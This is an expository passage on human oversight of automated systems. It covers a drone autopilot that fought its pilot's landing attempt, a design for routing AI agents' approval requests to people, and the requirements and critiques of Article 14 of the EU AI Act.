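An intervention can fail because the controller resumes its own plan. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war, and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 as the worst examples. In both crashes, flight software responded to a false reading of the wing's angle by pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

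The team lost one of its own aircraft in a similar way. A pilot was manually flying a vertical-takeoff drone when a critical low-battery alert appeared. The pilot switched to hover mode to land immediately, but the low battery also triggered an automatic return to the launch point, which made the drone climb. The pilot switched back to hover mode but now had to land from much higher, and the motors failed on the way down, probably because of the battery. The researchers think the drone would probably have landed safely if the autopilot had not interfered with the first attempt.

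The pilot's and the autopilot's plans for a low battery were each reasonable, but together they used more power than either would have alone. A rule for who was in control was needed to prevent this. The pilot's command to land could have blocked the automatic return until the drone was on the ground or the pilot gave up control. The display should also show who has control and what would end it, so that neither the pilot nor the software wrongly leaves the flying to the other.

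Drone Response partly addresses repeated disagreements about sightings. If the operator rejects a sighting, the system records the rejection and the location, and uses both when it next calculates its confidence. Later reports of the same object can then fall below the alert threshold. This stops the drone from repeatedly raising the same false sighting, but it could also suppress the next report of a real victim whom the operator wrongly rejected. The suppression should therefore end after a short time or when a drone gets a clearer view.

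Much of this is still only a design. By 2024, the team had built the displays that track each drone's task and the interface that enables and disables buttons. It had partly built the alert system and the rules for resolving conflicts, but had not yet added the workload score or the general protection against tug-of-war to the full system. It had tested the interfaces with people only in simulation, where a crash has no real consequences. The work details what a controller needs to work with an operator, but not how many drones an operator could then supervise.

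### When, who, what and where

Software agents that carry out office tasks need similar arrangements. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (April 2026) describes a design that moves human oversight out of the agents and into a shared service. A company could then change its rules for approving payments in one place, without rewriting every agent that makes payments.

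The design separates four questions:

| Question | What the service settles | Example for the web service |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Which risks, doubts or policies require a person | The controller wants to remove more than three servers at once |
| Who? | Which role has the authority and expertise | The engineer on call for that site |
| What? | Whether the person approves, corrects or only monitors | The engineer can approve or reject the removal |
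| Where? | Which channel carries the request | A text message during an outage, email for routine matters |

An agent sends the service a description of the proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approving it. The service determines whether those criteria require a person. If they do, it finds the right person and forwards the request. The agent either checks repeatedly for an answer or gives the service an address to send it to.

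Separating the questions makes some faults easier to find. If a request reaches a manager who doesn't understand it, the problem is who receives it, and lowering the alert threshold would make it worse. But none of the four questions covers how long the agent should wait or what it should do if no answer comes. An agent that keeps checking until it gets an answer would leave the web service short of servers throughout the operator's lunch break. A fifth question, "how long?", would need an answer and a fallback for each type of action.

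The design also treats repeated approvals of similar actions as a sign that the company could automate them. Like the delivery robot that learned from its supervisor's overrides, the service could count inattention as approval. The paper reports no evaluation, so it does not show whether the design leads to better or faster decisions.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's provider must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

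- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

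None of this requires a person to approve every decision, so a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 of the Act covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The second is AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. An ordinary website's autoscaler would probably fall into neither group. The Act mostly does not apply directly to some products in the second group, such as cars and civil drones. The laws for those sectors are due to adopt corresponding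 requirements instead, and in 2026 lawmakers moved industrial machinery to the same arrangement.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The amending law on EUR-Lex sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

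### Does a duty to oversee create the ability?

Critics object that a law can require oversight without making anyone able to provide it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and notice fewer of their failures. It says Article 14 does not seriously address this problem. Telling people about automation bias may do little to prevent it.

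Companies must find somebody with the competence, training and authority to override the system, but McClune (2026) argues in an opinion column, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that nobody explains who that person is or how to enforce the requirement. At many companies, she writes, it is a former senior employee whom the company let go and now pays as a contractor to supervise the software that took over the work.

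The EU AI Act does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 first requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee effectively, and it applies alongside the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Governance specialists in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise say that oversight is not meant to catch every problem, and that it depends on the overseer's training, authority and understanding of AI.

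Article 14 therefore requires more than watching, but it does not specify how to tell whether oversight is effective. It sets no maximum number of systems per person, no response time and no minimum rate of detecting faults. A company could provide a clear display, a stop button and training on automation bias, yet still assign one operator ten of the drones in the earlier example, leaving the average request waiting 69 seconds. A drill with usual staffing and several simultaneous faults would show whether the operator can find and stop each one before its deadline.
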